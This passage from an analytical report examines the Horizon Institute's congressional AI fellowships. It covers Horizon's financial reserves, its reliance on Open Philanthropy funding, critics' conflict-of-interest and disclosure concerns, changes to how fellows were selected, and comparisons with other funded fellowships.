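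Founders Pledge told donors that Horizon's work was "highly scalable", meaning that extra money could support more people without necessarily displacing other funders. This is less convincing in light of the 2024 accounts, which show that Horizon ended the year with assets worth nearly four years of spending at the 2024 rate. Another gift might have gone into reserves before it paid for any more fellows. However, some of those assets may have been promised grants not yet received, or money that donors had restricted to particular uses. Higher salaries, senior fellows and the Accelerator will also use up the reserves faster.

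In 2024, Horizon's assets grew much faster than its spending, and its totals since then don't suggest a sharp increase in the number of fellows. Money was probably not the main limit on its growth. In 2021, Open Philanthropy worried about finding enough suitable applicants and enough people to run the programme, and both may still be harder to find than money.

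## The dispute over Horizon's independence from its first funder

Horizon could start quickly because one funder with strong views about AI paid for its launch. Since October 2023, journalists, a government watchdog, AI researchers and a Republican senator have objected that fellowships this funder supports give private donors too much influence over AI policy. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and that host organisations decide what fellows do.

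### The critics' case

Bordelon's POLITICO report came out on October 13, 2023, while Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter, summarised the findings. Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who backed licensing for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

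Open Philanthropy also had links to companies that new AI laws would affect. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy announced the fellowship a few months later. In 2025, to avoid the appearance of a conflict, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity, which now stands to profit from it instead of him.

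A funder in this position can gain influence without giving anyone orders. If it picks people who already share its concerns and pays them to work where laws are written, many of them will probably push for policies it favors. They may also be the only people in the office who know the subject well.

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner quoted him as saying that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description fits a company lending out its own employees better than it fits Horizon, a nonprofit that recruits people from many backgrounds, though Blumenthal's fellow comes closest to fitting it. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that former employees of AI companies do not necessarily support them, and that some are quite critical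 because of what they saw there.

### Disclosure

In Bordelon's report, David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who once chaired the Office of Congressional Ethics, raised the question of disclosure. The public may not know that an outside organisation is paying a senator's adviser. Lazzaro compared the fellowships with corporate lobbying, on which Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million in 2022, about 24 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first cohort. But companies have to report their federal lobbying spending, and lobbyists, unlike the fellows, do not work inside a congressional office for a year.

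Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the issue in July 2024. In a letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he wrote that agencies do not have to tell OPM about assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. He asked for a list of everyone working for the department under the Act or similar programmes, with their duties and written agreements. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* announced similar letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation.

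Cruz cited Bordelon's report and named Moskovitz, but not Horizon. He concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy from the inside, but did not show that any company had told a fellow what to do. The Washington Examiner returned to the letters in April 2026 but reported no findings from the inquiry, and Cruz's office did not comment. In support of Horizon, Founders Pledge quotes politicians including Cruz, who remarked on how little Congress knows about AI.

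Lazzaro called the funder's influence covert, which seems too strong. Open Philanthropy published the names and hosts of its first cohort, and Founders Pledge points donors to a list of Horizon's fellows and their accomplishments. But this disclosure is voluntary, and someone following a bill would have to know about Horizon to look for it.

### Long-term risks and present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, objected to the ideas they thought the network was spreading. They believed that talk of future catastrophe distracts lawmakers from harm that AI already does, for example through biased systems. Venkatasubramanian also questioned how likely the predicted catastrophes were and what evidence supported them.

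Zwetsloot replied that Horizon does not tell fellows what policy positions to take. He pointed out that they had worked on various subjects, including auditing AI tools for equity, which is close to what Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to care about. These examples are evidence against the idea that every fellow works on long-term risk, though they are too few to show how most fellows spend their time.

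Critics also suspected that the funder's preferred rules would help companies it had links to. Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Bordelon that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt start-ups building less dangerous systems. Venkatasubramanian thought any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would favour the companies already in the lead.

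Who is right depends largely on where a law sets the threshold. If only models that are very expensive to build need a licence, most start-ups won't need one. But a company that later grows past the threshold would have to get a licence while competing with rivals that already have one.

### Selection for shared priorities

The critics' best evidence is in Open Philanthropy's own calls for applicants. In 2021, it said it would look for "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", alongside fit for policy work and some relevant expertise. On the application form, it asked applicants how their interests and plans fitted its goals for technology, and asked for a short essay proposing one policy that the US government should pursue. The essay was a reasonable test of policy writing, but selectors could also see from it what applicants wanted the government to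 do.

When someone asked that August how the programme differed from TechCongress and AAAS, Open Philanthropy replied that fellows would have a very similar experience. One difference was in selection, because Open Philanthropy was "particularly excited" to support people who shared its focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies.

A year later, Open Philanthropy (2022) dropped the word "longtermist" but still wanted applicants to share, to some degree, its priorities in "AI, biosecurity, and other global risks". The change made this condition easier to meet for someone who worried about the next pandemic but had no interest in the far future.

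By October 2023, Horizon was saying that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. According to the Washington Examiner, it has since said that it does not screen for ideological alignment at all. The policy must therefore have changed after the 2022 call, either when Horizon took over selecting the second cohort or when it wrote its own call for the third.

This timing helps Bordelon's case. The third cohort did not start until 2024, so every fellow working in Washington when his report came out had applied under a call that asked for alignment. Horizon may well have described its new policy accurately, but the policy could not have covered the first cohort and may not have fully covered the second.

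The condition was probably fairly loose in practice, though. Open Philanthropy asked only for "sufficient" alignment, and the first cohort included a researcher on algorithmic fairness and someone who went to work on COVID tests. Applicants could also have described their interests to suit the funder.

Dropping the condition may not have changed the mix of fellows. Horizon's call for its 2026 cohort appeared on an effective altruism site's opportunities board, where people in the movement were especially likely to see it. Universities have also circulated Horizon's calls, which should bring in people with no connection to effective altruism. An anonymous survey of fellows' views on AI, taken when they joined, would be much better evidence than the wording of a call.

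### Who decides what fellows do

Horizon told the Washington Examiner that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization", but Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that the work was up to the fellow and the host. His version seems more realistic, because fellows choose which offices to pursue and specialists usually have some say in what they work on. Neither version gives Horizon or its donors a role in setting the work.

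The Examiner reported on November 6, 2025, that nine fellows had been placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and that the conservative Heritage Foundation was also a host. These placements are good evidence that Horizon does not serve one party. A 2024 survey found that 70 percent of effective altruists lean left (cited in Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*), so a programme that placed members of the movement with like-minded politicians would probably have produced a different split.

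But the critics' main complaint is about views on AI, not party. A funder that wanted Congress to take catastrophic risk seriously would want fellows in both parties' offices, since major legislation usually needs votes from both.

There is less evidence about fellows' own opinions. An anonymous source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls, and that some are sceptical. The source was probably friendly to Horizon and was relying on social contact with fellows. The Examiner also found that some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing overly burdensome regulation. Those essays are stronger evidence because the fellows expressed, under their own names, views that many effective altruists would dispute.

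### Export controls and proof of influence

The Examiner's example of influence was export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to countries such as China. Many effective altruists support these controls because they worry about China's military use of AI and its lack of safeguards on research. The Examiner found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mentioned export controls. One had supported the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them.

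A fellow at that bureau would be expected to work on export controls. The fellow's specific topic is more suggestive, because it was how the controls might reduce risks from AI and biology combined, and AI and biology were Open Philanthropy's two main interests in the fellowship. The fellow may have brought that interest to the bureau, or the bureau may have wanted someone to study it.

Both fellows received offers to stay in government. The Examiner presented this as a way for Horizon's influence to last, while Horizon counts such offers as success. Both can be true, because a programme that turns temporary advisers into permanent officials will have a lasting effect on policy if those officials share a particular outlook.

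While the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow, it worked with Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. In August 2025, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the GAIN AI Act.

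The fellow may have influenced Banks, but the dates fit other explanations equally well. National security hawks also favour export controls, as the Examiner pointed out, and a senator who already wanted a harder line on China might have hosted a fellow to help him pursue it. A reporter would need more specific evidence of influence, such as a draft the fellow wrote or a colleague's account of who proposed a provision.

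Much the same is true of Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal. Bordelon showed that Open Philanthropy was paying for people in offices at the centre of AI legislation, which was newsworthy. But a fellow's presence in an office does not show that the fellow changed the senator's position. The Senate was also holding listening sessions with technology executives that autumn, so senators could have heard about licensing or catastrophic risk from many other people.

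Fellows could still have a good deal of influence, especially in the House. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is* that no House member appeared to employ anyone dedicated entirely to AI. Personal staff usually cover AI along with several other subjects and get their technical knowledge from committee staff. A full-time specialist is very useful in such an office, but few colleagues can check their advice. Horizon cites this shortage of expertise as a reason for its work, but the shortage also makes its choice of fellows more important.

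### Donors and financial dependence

Horizon has a written fundraising policy under which it works independently of its donors. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down money from anyone who seems to want to use the fellowship to influence "specific policy outcomes". He also said the relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the beginning.

This policy would rule out a donor who offered money in return for help with a licensing bill. It would not obviously rule out funding for Open Philanthropy's aim in 2021, which was to get more people who shared its priorities into policy work. That aim was much broader than any single policy outcome, but critics could reasonably see it as a way of influencing policy. Zwetsloot could also have run the project without interference while choosing fellows by criteria that matched the funder's goals.

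Outsiders can only roughly estimate how much Horizon depends on Open Philanthropy financially. Horizon's 2022 income came entirely from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. That income exceeded Horizon's total spending from 2022 through 2024 and made up about 40 percent of its estimated income over those three years. The real share could be higher if either funder gave more in 2023 or 2024.

The Chronicle named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. The Lonsdale fund is presumably connected to Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor and Republican donor, which would support Horizon's statement that its donors "span the ideological spectrum". The Examiner reported that Horizon has also received millions of dollars from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That foundation manages donor-advised funds, accounts through which wealthy people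 recommend grants, so naming it does not identify the original donors, who could include Moskovitz and Tuna.

Horizon's large reserves make it easier to refuse a donor's excessive demands, but most of that money may have come from Open Philanthropy itself. If Horizon published each major donor's share of its income every year, it would be much easier to tell whether Open Philanthropy has become the "one among multiple funders" that Zwetsloot wanted.

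### Comparison with other fellowships

Many of these objections apply to any fellowship with outside funding. One programme that Open Philanthropy called partly analogous in 2021, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellowship, places people in Congress and the executive branch. A health foundation that pays for health policy staff also has an interest in the subject they work on. AAAS and TechCongress fellows advise offices that do not pay their full cost, so Skaggs's concern about disclosure applies to them too.

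Open Philanthropy's fellowship differed from those of AAAS and TechCongress mainly in asking fellows to agree with the funder's priorities. Once Horizon dropped that condition, the main differences were that it relied heavily on one donor at the start and that this donor had links to AI companies. A fellowship funded by AI companies would have a more direct conflict of interest, because the companies would be paying staff who might write the rules for the companies' products.

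Wealthy individuals have also paid for executive branch staff outside the usual fellowships. Cruz's letter cited earlier POLITICO reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had helped fund associates' jobs in the White House science office. Technology executives helped pay for dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

The Examiner made a similar complaint about CSET in its April 2026 report. Matheny, then a White House official, used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, which Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy had funded almost entirely. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan went on to help design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

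Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledged that his ties to CSET did not mean its donors had dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Public funding of Horizon's fellows might therefore settle the complaint about outside pay but not the one about selection.

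Horizon's connection to effective altruism has become a bigger political risk since Bordelon's report. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other Trump administration officials publicly attacked the movement, partly over its warnings about AI. Forlini described the attacks as a way to discredit wider public concern before it led to legislation. The attacks could make executive branch offices more reluctant to take Horizon fellows, whatever the fellows believe.

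Offices can also hire their own specialists. In October 2026, Irwin reported that Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting an AI fellow for his personal staff. Irwin expected other members to follow, although each would have to pay from the office budget for someone Horizon might have provided for free.
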